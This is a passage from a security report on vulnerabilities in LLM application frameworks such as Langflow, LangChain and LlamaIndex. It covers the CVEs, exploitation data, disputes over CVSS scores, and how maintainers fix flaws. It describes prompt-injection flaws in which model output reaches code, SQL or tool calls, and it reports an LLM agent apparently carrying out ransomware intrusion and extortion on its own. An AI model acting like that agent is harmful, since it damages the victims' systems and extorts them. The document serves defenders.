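In CVE-2026-18729, one component that runs Python lacked the check applied to the others. Langflow lets one flow run another and adjust its settings, but the filter on those adjustments blocked only a field named exactly "code", so a user could supply Python in a field with another name.

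CVE-2026-19295 let a user run operating-system commands through a flow's type descriptions, which Langflow did not treat as code. These descriptions record what type of data each input expects, such as a number or a date. Langflow passed them to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, which evaluated them with `eval`. The city in Semantic Kernel's hotel search reached `eval` in much the same way.

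An attacker could exploit the bulletin's third flaw, CVE-2026-19286, without an account. Langflow has several public routes for running a flow, and most of them first check that the flow does not execute code. The route for Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents call one another, skipped this check. The attack worked only if the operator had turned on A2A and published an agent flow that required no login.

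IBM's ratings for CVE-2026-19286 and CVE-2026-18729 are identical except that the second flaw requires an account, which lowers its score from 9.8 to 8.8. CVE-2026-19295 also requires an account but scores 9.9, because IBM judged that the damage could spread beyond Langflow. But on a server with automatic login, every visitor already has an account, so a flaw rated 8.8 is about as dangerous as one rated 9.8.

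All three flaws affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.11.1, and version 1.11.2 fixed them. IBM offered no workaround. Four days later, IBM (2026) reported another code injection flaw, with a score of 8.8, that affects versions up to 1.11.2, and recommended 1.11.3. Version 1.11.5 had already been out for three days. Operators should therefore treat the version in a bulletin as a minimum and install the latest release.

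Langflow's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to find and use tools, gave attackers more ways into the server. Through MCP, Langflow can offer its flows as tools to other programs. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists flaws in these features that version 1.11.0 fixed. They include an authentication bypass (CVE-2026-8446), a way around a rule that only the server itself could change MCP settings (CVE-2026-9077), and three flaws that let an attacker run commands or code (CVE-2026-17623, CVE-2026-17625 and CVE-2026-17630). Another flaw, CVE-2026-17626, let an attacker read and tamper with sensitive files on the server.

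### An unfinished repair to automatic login

CVE-2026-9198 also starts with automatic login. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes it as a chain of weaknesses that lets someone with no account execute code remotely, with a score of 9.8. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on August 4, 2026, and by later that month the attack method was public.

In October, IBM disclosed that an earlier fix to Langflow's automatic login had been incomplete. The developers had made the administrator tokens expire sooner, but anyone could still get them by requesting a session from the automatic login endpoint. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-93680.

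A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it makes little difference if the thief can request a new one at any time. The earlier repair may have been the fix for CVE-2026-9198, but neither Trent nor IBM's summary makes this connection.

IBM's bulletin of October 28 covers four flaws in Langflow itself. All four affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. Every version mentioned so far as a fix for an earlier flaw was therefore still vulnerable to these four.

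| CVE | Account needed | Possible result | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | No | Getting past the login | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | No | Running any code on the server | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Yes, with few rights | Running operating-system commands through the Agentic Assistant | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-110192 | Yes | Reading poorly protected credentials | 6.5 |

According to Trent, the two critical flaws work together. A stranger who gets an administrator's session through automatic login can also use the MCP tools to edit and run flows, which can contain Python. The missing login check is so damaging because each of these features works as its developers intended.

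The Hacker News notes that IBM did not state in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are also vulnerable. The public test for CVE-2026-93680, a module in the security-testing toolkit Metasploit, doesn't settle this because its author tried it with automatic login on. The module connects to a server without credentials and lists the available tools, but does not run code. Its author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected. IBM's wider range is the safer guide for operators, and turning off automatic login may not be enough to protect a server.

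CVE-2026-110193 is the only one of the four that involves a language model. Langflow's built-in Agentic Assistant writes components for users, and Langflow scans the generated code before running it. Trent attributes the flaw to dangerous patterns that the scan did not block, which makes the scan similar to the incomplete filters in LangChain and Langroid. IBM describes the assistant as generating or submitting the code, so it is unclear whether an attacker always needs the model.

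The day after the bulletin, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws. An operator who tries to judge each flaw separately will probably fall behind.

### How far the attacks have gone

As of October 30, 2026, the KEV catalog listed six Langflow flaws. Reiter and colleagues list twelve from VulnCheck's separate catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Only one of the twelve was added before 2026. The scores in the table come from different versions of CVSS.

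| CVE | Type of flaw | CVSS score | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication | 9.8 | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Poor check of a request's origin | 9.4 | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of functions from an untrusted source | 9.8 | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | 9.3 | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
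| CVE-2026-21445 | Missing authentication | 8.8 | April 9, 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Path traversal | 8.8 | June 8, 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Code injection | 9.8 | June 24, 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Authorisation bypass | 8.4 | June 26, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2024-37014 | Code injection | 9.8 | August 1, 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 9.8 | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
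| CVE-2026-55450 | Exposed sensitive information | 9.3 | August 9, 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Path traversal | 8.7 | August 11, 2026 | No |

CISA listed CVE-2026-9198 on the same day as VulnCheck, but listed CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did. CVE-2026-0768 was not among the six flaws CISA listed, although attackers were exploiting it by September. An operator who waits for CISA's KEV listing before upgrading could therefore be months late.

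A listing also doesn't show how many servers attackers have taken over, and most of the available figures count attempts. Between August 19 and August 31, CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, recorded requests matching CVE-2026-33497 from 275 internet addresses. It could not confirm that any of the requests obtained a key. CrowdSec had details of 251 addresses from the 30 days to August 31, and 157 of those belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, so a few people renting servers may have sent much of the traffic.

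The requests peaked on August 28 and had mostly stopped two days later. CrowdSec thinks the senders may have been collecting keys to use later, in which case the drop in traffic does not mean the danger has passed. Operators had about five months to upgrade between GitHub's advisory in March and the first request CrowdSec saw. A template for an automated scanner appeared in July.

Attempts to exploit other Langflow flaws are also common. In a September post that Intruder quotes, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, counted 3,968 connection attempts for CVE-2025-3248 and 4,770 for CVE-2026-0770 in its traffic that week. In attacks on CVE-2025-34291, the recorded IP addresses belong to victims, not the attacker. CrowdSec explains that the attacker exploits a weakness in the default protection against cross-site request forgery by tricking a Langflow user into sending the harmful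 request.

VulnCheck gathered better evidence by putting real, vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys, and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Because the attacks hit VulnCheck's own servers, the figure is not a count of victims.

The decoys also recorded what attackers did after gaining access. One decoy ran Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login enabled. It went online on May 12, 2026, and an attacker had control of it by May 20. Over the next two weeks, the attacker installed remote-access software and a program that collected passwords and keys. On another decoy, an attacker mined cryptocurrency, turned off the server's audit log and later used the machine to look for other targets.

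At least one real intrusion has a detailed public account. ManageEngine's *JADEPUFFER* summarises findings that the security company Sysdig published on July 1, 2026. Sysdig assesses JADEPUFFER as the first documented ransomware operation in which a language model carried out both the intrusion and the extortion, with no person entering commands. The operation exploited CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after the flaw was fixed. According to another post that Intruder quotes, the agent corrected one failed attempt and retried within 31 seconds.

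Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a separate automated campaign in which attackers used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which work like passwords for programs. Agents then used the stolen secrets to act inside the affected organisations. These compromises were confirmed, but the attackers did not get in through Langflow.

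The connection to Langflow comes from VulnCheck. According to posts from November 9 that Intruder quotes, someone using an address that Microsoft had tied to the campaign also broke into one of VulnCheck's decoys through CVE-2025-3248. The attacker looked for the cloud and AI provider keys that Langflow stores and found a way to decrypt them. The shared address suggests the same operator but doesn't prove it, since different people can use the same rented server. The break-in does show that someone was still looking for Langflow servers with a flaw made public in April 2025.

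*Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports no known attacks using the October flaws as of November 3, only six days after IBM's bulletin. By then, the Metasploit module had already made vulnerable servers easier to find.

### What operators have to do

IBM's only remedy for the October flaws is version 1.13.0. Langflow's developers released version 1.12.8 on the same day, October 22, but an operator who chose that smaller upgrade to avoid disruption would still be vulnerable.

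Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default. Operators who used it should prepare their existing account for password sign-in before upgrading, or they may be locked out. They should also back up the database, the secret key and any uploaded files. Langflow's documentation warns against deleting and reinstalling the program to regain access, because this can permanently remove the flows.

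Trent recommends confirming after the upgrade that automatic login is off, requiring a key or login for each project's MCP connection, and limiting which networks can reach the server. A server that only employees use can usually be kept on the company's private network, where a stranger would find it much harder to exploit the next missing login check.

Upgrading does not invalidate anything an attacker has already copied. An attacker with a stolen signing key can still create tokens that the repaired server accepts, so CrowdSec advises operators to upgrade first and then replace the key. If they replaced the key before upgrading, an attacker could read the new one. Langflow may also need the old key to decrypt stored credentials, so it would be sensible to have copies of those credentials elsewhere before replacing it.

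Cornelißen adds that if a server was open to the internet, its operator should treat every stored key for model providers and databases as compromised and replace it. Keys should be replaced even if they were encrypted. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on secret handling, also from August 5, reports that when an operator chose a secret shorter than 32 characters, Langflow generated the encryption key with a random number generator unsuitable for cryptography (CVE-2026-8470). An attacker who controls the server may also be able to decrypt the credentials in the same way Langflow does.

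The company behind the assistant at Miller's would need to replace its signing key, its model provider key and its order database password, and revoke the old ones. If the logs contain signs of a break-in, or if nobody kept logs, the company should also move its flows to a freshly installed server and check the Python in each custom component before running it. The attackers on VulnCheck's decoys installed software that would have kept running after a Langflow upgrade.

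## How common each flaw is, how severe, and how often the model is involved

An attacker could exploit nearly all of Langflow's flaws without influencing a language model. Two studies of published vulnerabilities suggest that this is normal for AI software, but their percentages are hard to compare because they define and count flaws very differently.

### What 529 vulnerabilities consisted of

Wang and colleagues selected 567 GitHub projects that had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year. They found usable vulnerability reports for 77 of these projects, leaving out reports from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Two researchers labelled the flaws independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

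They classed 431 of the 529 vulnerabilities (81.5%) as conventional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models. Path traversal, the type of flaw that exposed Langflow's signing key, was the largest conventional group, with 121 cases. The table shows their counts for the flaws discussed here. Its last column shows whether an attack has to involve the model, which is the test used by Ma and colleagues.

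| Flaw | Number | Class in the study | Attack needs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 28 | Specific to language models | No |
| SSRF | 23 | Conventional | No |
| Prompt injection leading to code or command injection | 11 | Specific to language models | Yes |
| Template injection in prompt templates | 7 | Specific to language models | No |
| Prompt injection leading to SQL injection | 5 | Specific to language models | Yes |
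| Prompt injection leading to SSRF | 1 | Specific to language models | Yes |

These rows add up to 75, about one in seven of the total, but they are not complete counts of each type. Ordinary SQL injection and template injection are in a mixed group of 17, and other unsafe deserialization is in a mixed group of 45. XXE is not listed by name.

Only one of the 24 SSRF flaws depended on prompt injection. The model was involved much more often in code injection, with 11 cases compared with 20 in the conventional code injection category. This is to be expected, since many early frameworks ran model-written Python on purpose.

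Agent frameworks had 41 vulnerabilities across 12 projects, an average of 3.4 each. RAG frameworks had 21 across only two projects, which is too few to show that RAG software is generally worse. Libraries for plugins and tool calls had four across three projects. Chat interfaces and other front-end applications had far more, with 210 across 21 projects. These applications accept requests directly from users, whereas a library is exposed only through the programs built with it.

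The figures also predate all the Spring AI flaws described earlier and almost all of Langflow's because, according to Ma and colleagues, the dataset covers 2023 and 2024.

### The servers behind the 45.6%

Wang and colleagues then estimated how many public servers were running vulnerable software. They selected 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects and searched for those projects on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines that can identify a product by details such as its page title or icon. The search returned 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded when the researchers contacted them.

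The researchers worked out which version each server was running, usually by querying the server, and compared it with the versions in the advisories. They found that 28,870 servers, or 45.6%, had at least one remotely exploitable flaw.

Ollama (which runs models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a visual builder for AI applications) accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable servers. RAGFlow had fewer servers, but a higher share of them were vulnerable (1,288 of 1,535, or 83.9%). Two RAGFlow flaws that let an attacker run code affected 1,165 servers between them.

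Langflow's rate was much lower, at most 40 vulnerable servers out of 987, but this mostly reflects how little anyone had reported about Langflow by then. Of the twelve Langflow flaws in VulnCheck's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, only one has an identifier from before 2025.

A version number is also imperfect evidence. The researchers did not attack the servers, so some may have had the vulnerable feature turned off, and some operators may have fixed the code without changing the version number. More importantly for agent frameworks, this method can't detect a library like LangChain, which has no web page of its own to recognise, so we can infer almost nothing from the 45.6% about how many LangChain applications are vulnerable.

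### The 41 flaws that need the model

Ma and colleagues count a flaw as model-mediated only if it is "triggered by the action of LLMs". Among 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components on huntr's bounty list, they identified 41 such flaws and another 75 that are in software built around language models but do not need the model. They judged the other 2,772 to be unrelated to language models. The count of 41 is cautious because they left out flaws for which the evidence was insufficient.

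They sorted the 41 flaws into five categories:

| What happens to the model's output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | LangChain's LLMMathChain (CVE-2023-29374) |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 | SQL queries in LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911) |
| It selects a tool or supplies a tool's arguments | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server, a document conversion tool (CVE-2025-5273) |
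| A web page displays it unsafely | 4 | The chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT (CVE-2024-3402) |
| Other code parses it or acts on its structure | 3 | The tool-call parser in vLLM, a program for running models (CVE-2025-9141) |

About two-thirds of the 41 flaws that need the model have CWE numbers for code, SQL, command or general injection. The 75 that do not need the model are more like typical web application flaws. Path traversal, cross-site scripting, SSRF and resource exhaustion are all common among them.

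Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 model-mediated flaws (51.2%) were critical. In the body of the paper, they report that this share is on average 28.8 percentage points higher than for other flaws in language-model software and 35.1 points higher than for conventional software, but in the abstract they give the differences as 15.5 and 30.3. They do not explain the discrepancy. The figures in the body are averages over several datasets, so the abstract may use a different selection, or it may come from an earlier draft.

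In both versions, model-mediated flaws are more often critical, but the size of the gap would be uncertain even without the discrepancy. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a result of 51.2% would be compatible with a true share from about 36% to 66%.

The gap also doesn't show that involving a model makes a flaw worse. Nearly half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run code, and such flaws usually get high scores whoever wrote the code. A fairer test would compare those flaws with code execution flaws that don't need a model.

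### Why the studies disagree

Most of the difference between Wang and colleagues' 18.5% and Ma and colleagues' 1.4% (41 out of 2,888) comes from their definitions.

Wang and colleagues' broader test also covers flaws in the files and tools around a model. Of their 98 specific flaws, 54 are in the handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, 16 are in tools for managing models and prompts, and 4 are in distributed training. One example is CVE-2024-5389 in Lunary, a tool for monitoring AI applications. It is an ordinary missing permission check that let users from one organisation edit another's prompts. Wang and colleagues accept that these flaws come from traditional attack methods, but count them as specific because they affect language-model workflows.

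Under the narrower definition, an attack on Lunary would not count, because it doesn't require influencing a model. Without these three groups, Wang and colleagues have 24 flaws left (4.5% of their total), all involving a program that trusts a model's output. Ma and colleagues also checked an older dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities and found that only 11 (0.9%) needed a model. The three estimates therefore range from about 1% to 5%, and the remaining differences are probably because the datasets cover different projects. Huntr's list, for example, includes deep-learning frameworks and more basic computing software.

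The 41 flaws are more useful as examples than as part of a ratio. Dividing 41 by the 116 flaws that Ma and colleagues kept gives a much higher figure, 35%, but that total probably leaves out some ordinary flaws. It includes 75 of them, while Wang and colleagues found about 500 in fewer projects. Ma and colleagues built their dataset partly to test automatic repair, so they may have kept only flaws they could reproduce, though they do not give this as a reason.

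Huntr supplied about two-thirds of Wang and colleagues' flaws and 148 of the 180 in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, a study of software packages by Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025). These shares somewhat exaggerate huntr's role, because when a flaw appeared in several databases, Hu and colleagues kept huntr's copy, which had more detail, and Wang and colleagues apparently did the same. Even so, huntr's bounties influence where people look for flaws.

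Popularity has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues found 180 vulnerabilities in 13,486 packages, or one for every 75, while Wang and colleagues found an average of seven per project. Differences in expertise are unlikely to explain the gap, because three researchers worked on both studies. Wang and colleagues chose well-known projects and included complete applications. Hu and colleagues searched the main Python and JavaScript package registries, where many packages are small and may never have had a security review. Hu and colleagues' method also excludes Spring AI, which is written in Java.

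The rules for assigning identifiers also affect CVE counts. Several LlamaIndex vector stores share one CVE for SQL injection, while Spring AI's query flaws have at least eleven. PALChain has two CVEs for what was probably one mistake. A maintainer who reports each component separately will seem to have less secure software than one who reports them together.

A count of flaws also doesn't measure how far each one can spread. More than 1,300 packages in Hu and colleagues' data depend directly or indirectly on Hugging Face's Transformers, so one flaw there could matter more than dozens in packages that nobody else uses.

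### Scores for four similar flaws

Severity scores help less with this problem than they should. The four LangChain SSRF flaws in the table all let an attacker make a server request an address it should not, yet their scores range from 4.1 to 10.

| Component | CVE | CVSS score | What the attacker needs | Assumed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RequestsToolkit | CVE-2025-2828 | 10.0 | Network access only | Serious loss of secrets, data integrity and service |
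| RequestsToolkit | CVE-2025-2828 | 8.4 | High privileges and a user's participation | The same |
| RecursiveUrlLoader (Python) | CVE-2024-0243 | 8.1 | Network access, but the attack is difficult | The same |
| WebResearchRetriever | CVE-2024-3095 | 7.7 | An account with few rights | Serious loss of secrets |
| WebResearchRetriever | CVE-2024-3095 | 4.8 | Physical access and an account, and the attack is difficult | Serious loss of secrets |
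| RecursiveUrlLoader (JavaScript) | CVE-2026-26019 | 4.1 | An account with few rights and a user's participation | Limited loss of secrets |

According to OpenCVE (2025), RequestsToolkit received a score of 8.4 when huntr published the CVE in June 2025 and a score of 10.0 three weeks later. The flaw and its description had not changed. The new score was calculated for an attacker who needs neither special rights nor anyone's help, which fits a public chatbot but not an internal tool that only administrators use.

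The WebResearchRetriever flaw has a severity score of 7.7 on OpenCVE and 4.8 on OSV. The lower score is hard to defend because it is based on the attacker needing physical access to the machine. The retriever fetches pages from the web, so an attacker can influence it from anywhere.

The two crawlers are the clearest comparison because both could follow a link off the permitted site. OpenCVE (2024) lists a severity score of 8.1 for the Python version, and OSV lists 4.1 for the JavaScript version. The higher score implies that an attacker could seriously alter data and disrupt the service, but these crawlers mainly download pages. The lower score implies only a limited leak. That score seems reasonable for most websites but too low for a server whose metadata service gives out cloud credentials.

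A flaw can have a high severity score and still be unlikely to be attacked. OpenCVE lists an EPSS estimate of 15.9% for RequestsToolkit but less than 1% for the Python crawler, although both score in the high or critical range.

### A disagreement over one answer

GitHub's score of 9.3 and NVD's of 8.2 for LangChain's reserved-key flaw, CVE-2025-68664, differ only because GitHub's assessment includes a change of scope.

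CVSS 3.1 calculates one sub-score for how easy an attack is and another for its impact. According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the ease sub-score is 3.9 in both NVD's and GitHub's assessments. The impact sub-score is 4.2 in NVD's assessment, which assumes no change of scope, and 4.7 in GitHub's, which assumes one. A change of scope also multiplies the total by 1.08. NVD's total is slightly more than 8.1, which the formula rounds up to 8.2, while GitHub's is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or about 9.3. The disagreement about scope alone moves the flaw from high to critical, which could affect how soon an operator repairs it.

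FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, explains scope in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. The scope changes if a flaw in a component under one security authority affects resources under another, such as when a program escapes from a virtual machine and reads files on the host. SQL injection usually does not change the scope, because the web application and its database normally share credentials.

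NVD's answer fits this guidance better, because LangChain runs inside the application and reads environment variables that the application could already read. FIRST advises analysts to count only the harm they are confident an attacker can achieve, which weighs against counting the other systems a stolen key might open. In its example, a flaw that reveals an administrator's password counts only as a loss of confidentiality if nobody knows whether the attacker can use it.

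GitHub's scores for related flaws are inconsistent on this point. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) records GitHub's score of 8.6 for the JavaScript version, again with a change of scope but no effect on data. For CVE-2026-44843, the later flaw in LangChain's list of permitted classes, OSV lists the GitHub advisory's score as 8.2 with no change of scope, the same assessment NVD gave the December flaw.

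CVSS 4 replaces this question with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems (FIRST, *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023). The separate ratings show more clearly what analysts think an attacker could reach, but analysts still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

### Scoring code that someone else will use

A finished product such as Langflow has its own login and default settings, so an analyst can check who can reach a flaw. But LangChain's developers do not know whether their web loader will be used in a public chatbot or in a script that one employee runs on a laptop.

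FIRST tells analysts to score a library for the reasonable worst case and, where possible, explain their assumptions. If a library converts images, for example, they should assume that some program will pass it unchecked images from strangers on the internet. Anyone assessing a particular application should then recalculate the score. If the application only opens local files, the attack counts as local, and if it never calls the faulty function, the score is 0. FIRST kept these rules in CVSS version 4.

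The RequestsToolkit flaw could therefore score 0 for the assistant at Miller's if its developers never used the toolkit, even though the flaw's public score is 10. A scanner that only checks installed versions would still report a critical vulnerability. The public records for RequestsToolkit and WebResearchRetriever also list the scorers' answers without their reasons, so an operator has to guess which kind of application the scorers had in mind.

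Analysts can also disagree about what a reasonable worst case is. FIRST excludes configurations that conflict with the vendor's documented guidance from that case. This partly supports Red Hat's low score for LangChain's Cypher chain flaw, while NVD's much higher score makes sense if many developers ignore the documentation. A framework with many warnings in its documentation could score lower than one with the same code and fewer warnings.

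Document loaders create a similar problem. FIRST says that analysts should usually treat a flaw in document parsing as local, even if the document came from a website. But under its rule for libraries, a flaw in processing images that a program accepts over the network counts as a network flaw. LangChain's Evernote loader reads files that could arrive either way, so an analyst could defend a network score or a local one.

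The standard questions don't cover how often a language model will do what an attacker wants. An analyst could describe an unreliable attack as difficult, but the TicketOracle results suggest that the right answer depends on the model, and the published score doesn't change when a developer switches models.

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity and advises against using it alone to assess risk. For Miller's, it would be more useful to check whether the assistant calls the vulnerable function, who can send it data, and which keys and internal systems the server can reach. The developers can find this out from their own code and network settings, and it may give them reason to fix a flaw rated 4.1 before one rated 10.

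## What fixes and safeguards achieve, and who is responsible for them

If the developers at Miller's find that their assistant calls a vulnerable function, they will normally install the fixed version. How much that helps depends on what the maintainers changed. An advisory can list a release as the fix whether the maintainers deleted the dangerous feature or only added a sentence to its documentation.

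### Four kinds of fix

| Kind of fix | Example | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the dangerous operation | LangChain's HTML splitter no longer accepts custom stylesheets | Anyone who does not upgrade, or who gets the same feature from another package |
| Constraining it | Spring AI escapes the values in search filters | Anyone whose data takes a route, or contains a character, that the maintainers overlooked |
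| Requiring the developer to opt in | LangChain's RequestsToolkit stops unless the developer sets a flag | Everyone who sets the flag |
| Warning in the documentation | LlamaIndex renamed its pickle component and told developers to load only safe data | Everyone who uses the component on data from outsiders |

Removing a risky feature protects best, because no input can reach an operation that no longer exists. But maintainers sometimes move a feature instead of deleting it. In July 2023, LangChain moved every component that had led to a CVE into a separate package, langchain-experimental (LangChain, 2023). The developers wanted to make the main package more robust while adding risky features faster elsewhere. However, PALChain's filter failed again in the new package. LangChain now warns users that parts of langchain-experimental may be dangerous outside a sandbox, and that code without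 a security notice is not necessarily safe.

Restricting an operation keeps the feature available, but the restriction has to block every route of attack. LlamaIndex's developers tried several ways to restrict model-written Python, including rejecting code that contained underscores, which are part of the names of Python's special attributes. OSV's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024) reports that attackers could still run commands without using underscores. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-397* (2026) describes CVE-2024-3098, another flaw from the same month, as a bypass of the fix for the 2023 PandasQueryEngine flaw.

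LlamaIndex also let the code import only nine listed modules, which is normally safer than listing forbidden ones. But according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024), only three of the nine are core Python libraries. The other six are large outside libraries such as pandas and NumPy, and permitting a library permits every function in it. HiddenLayer scores this weakness 7.8 and lists llama-index-experimental from version 0.10.29 as affected.

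Where developers apply the constraint also matters. In another LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-12911, a model could write a query that made the SQLite database attach a new database file, and so create files on the server. Ma and colleagues describe two repairs. LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authoriser, a feature that approves or refuses each action before the database performs it, to block attachment while still allowing ordinary reads. An AI coding agent that the researchers asked to repair the same flaw wrote a check that searched the query for forbidden words, which also rejected harmless queries that used a name such as "attach".

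An opt-in flag warns developers of a risk, but it can also shift responsibility to them. LangChain's disclosure programme currently excludes vulnerabilities that occur only after a developer has relaxed a secure default. LangChain therefore probably wouldn't treat an attack through a tool enabled with `allow_dangerous_requests` as a flaw in the framework. By contrast, LangGraph's strict mode for checkpoints is a protection that developers have to turn on, so those who do nothing remain exposed.

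A fix that only adds a warning changes the least, but it can still stop scanners from reporting the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1564* lists LlamaIndex's pickle flaw as affecting releases only up to 0.12.40, so a scanner that compares version numbers doesn't flag later releases, even though the renamed component apparently loads data as before.

### Why related flaws survive a fix

A vulnerability report usually describes one route to a dangerous operation, and maintainers tend to close only that route. LangChain needed follow-up fixes for redirects in its web loaders and for template classes that skipped a new check. huntr's list of LlamaIndex reports, *run-llama / llama_index*, includes a similar pair for ObsidianReader, which loads notes. CVE-2025-3046 involved symbolic links, files that point to other files, and CVE-2025-6210 involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

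Fixes also leave gaps in smaller projects. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines servers that offer tools through MCP. One server, Markdownify, had an SSRF flaw in a tool that fetches web pages. Its developers restricted the tool to web addresses outside private networks. A user then pointed out that the new check had the same gaps as the project it came from.

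Putting the address check in one shared function helps only if every part of the program that fetches pages calls it. Kennedy (2026), in *docs*, a proposed addition to LangChain's documentation, lists as a limitation that LangChain's own address checker cannot ensure that other code uses it before fetching a page.

A check at the sink, the point where untrusted data is finally used, covers every route the data can take to get there. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed HTML from the model without removing dangerous parts. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent tried to fix this by cleaning messages in the loop that normally prepares them, but messages already in their final format skipped the loop. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers cleaned messages at the point of display, which every message passes through.

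Researchers may also have little reason to look for related flaws. Under its February 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, LangChain encourages people to report similar vulnerabilities together but pays only the highest reward in the group. A researcher who checks ten more loaders for the same mistake therefore earns nothing extra.

### Who should make a feature safe

Framework maintainers argue that some features are powerful by design and that only an application's developer can decide how to limit them. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to grant few permissions, combine several layers of protection and assume that a model may use any access it has, such as deleting data if its database password allows that.

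Under its rules for vulnerability reports, LangChain considers it expected behaviour when a framework runs a developer's code, configuration or integrations as designed. It counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only when the injection exploits a flaw in the framework's code. An earlier version of the rules, from when LangChain used the bug bounty platform huntr, excluded all tools from bounties on the grounds that developers should understand the consequences of using them.

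LlamaIndex has set similar limits on what it covers. According to AddSearch's *Security Policy*, an archived copy of LlamaIndex's rules, vulnerabilities in LlamaIndex's core package and most integrations qualified for bounties, but those in experimental code did not. For LiteParse, its document-reading tool, LlamaIndex states that malicious input files are the user's responsibility. Anyone who builds a service that accepts documents from strangers has to add validation and isolation.

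Much of this is reasonable. Kennedy's draft describes a LangChain shell tool that passes the model's commands to the operating system unchecked and relies on separate settings to isolate it. Checking the commands would run into the same problem as filtering Python. Maintainers also receive many reports they consider weak. By early December 2026, LangChain's programme had accepted 25 of 190 submissions.

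Researchers answer that users mostly deploy software with its default settings. The clearest example is Langflow's automatic login, which was long on by default. Relying on warnings in the documentation is a problem too, since users may never read them.

Kennedy's draft stated that users who choose Jinja2 templates accept the remaining risk that an attacker will escape the sandbox. One of LangChain's reviewers similarly objected that the sandbox "isn't that sandboxed" and that most users do not know this.

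LangChain rates flaws in its open-source code by their realistic impact in common deployments, whereas FIRST tells analysts to score a library for the reasonable worst case. A maintainer and a public database can therefore give the same flaw very different severity ratings, even when each follows its own rules.

huntr's list for LlamaIndex shows how hard the line is to draw consistently. Nearly 30 reports dated June 22, 2025 have the label "informative", which bug bounty platforms generally use for reports that need no fix. They include SQL injection in several vector stores, SSRF in a web reader and several file-reading flaws. Yet some of the rejected reports resemble accepted ones:

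| Type of flaw | Accepted, with a CVE | Marked "informative" |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in vector stores | Several stores (CVE-2025-1793) | ClickHouse, BigQuery and PostgreSQL, in later reports |
| XML entities that exhaust memory | The sitemap parser (CVE-2025-3225) | XMLReader |
| Unsafe loading of pickle data | JsonPickleSerializer (CVE-2025-3108) | TxtaiVectorStore |

These titles and outcomes do not prove that anyone wrongly rejected a report. For instance, a function may receive input only from the developer, so an outsider cannot attack it. But an operator who reads only CVE records will not learn that anyone raised the issue.

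LangChain's present rules partly match the researchers' position, because they give priority to a project's default behaviour and to the configurations developers commonly use. Their exclusion of deprecated features is harder to defend. LangChain deprecated three features in its May 2026 serialization fix, and DepScope's *langchain core*, which reproduces LangChain's advisories, notes that they were not labelled as deprecated before then. Applications will probably go on using these features for years, and LangChain's rules would exclude any new flaw found in them during that time.

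The programme's page also records $13,250 in past bounties, but the programme no longer offers them, so fewer researchers may now look for flaws in LangChain.

### A rejected report and a deleted file

*Infrastructure Compromise* (Ponte, 2026) describes a case in which the only public record of this dispute is Ponte's own. Ponte, a security researcher, reported a path traversal flaw in llama-index-core through huntr on March 27, 2026. He found that functions for downloading datasets and saving data accepted a folder path without checking that it stayed inside a permitted folder. An attacker who could choose the path might overwrite other files on the server, including LlamaIndex's own code. Ponte lists versions up to 0.14.19 as affected and gives the flaw a score of 10.

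The report was ultimately marked "not applicable". By Ponte's account, the maintainers replied that a list of permitted file names already prevented the attack, and that users were responsible for security boundaries around the library. He correctly answered that the list controlled the name of a file but not its folder. But whether the flaw is a vulnerability depends on who supplies the path. His score of 10 is justified only if ordinary applications let a model or a stranger choose it. The test script he published does not show that they do, because it passes an unsafe path straight to the function.

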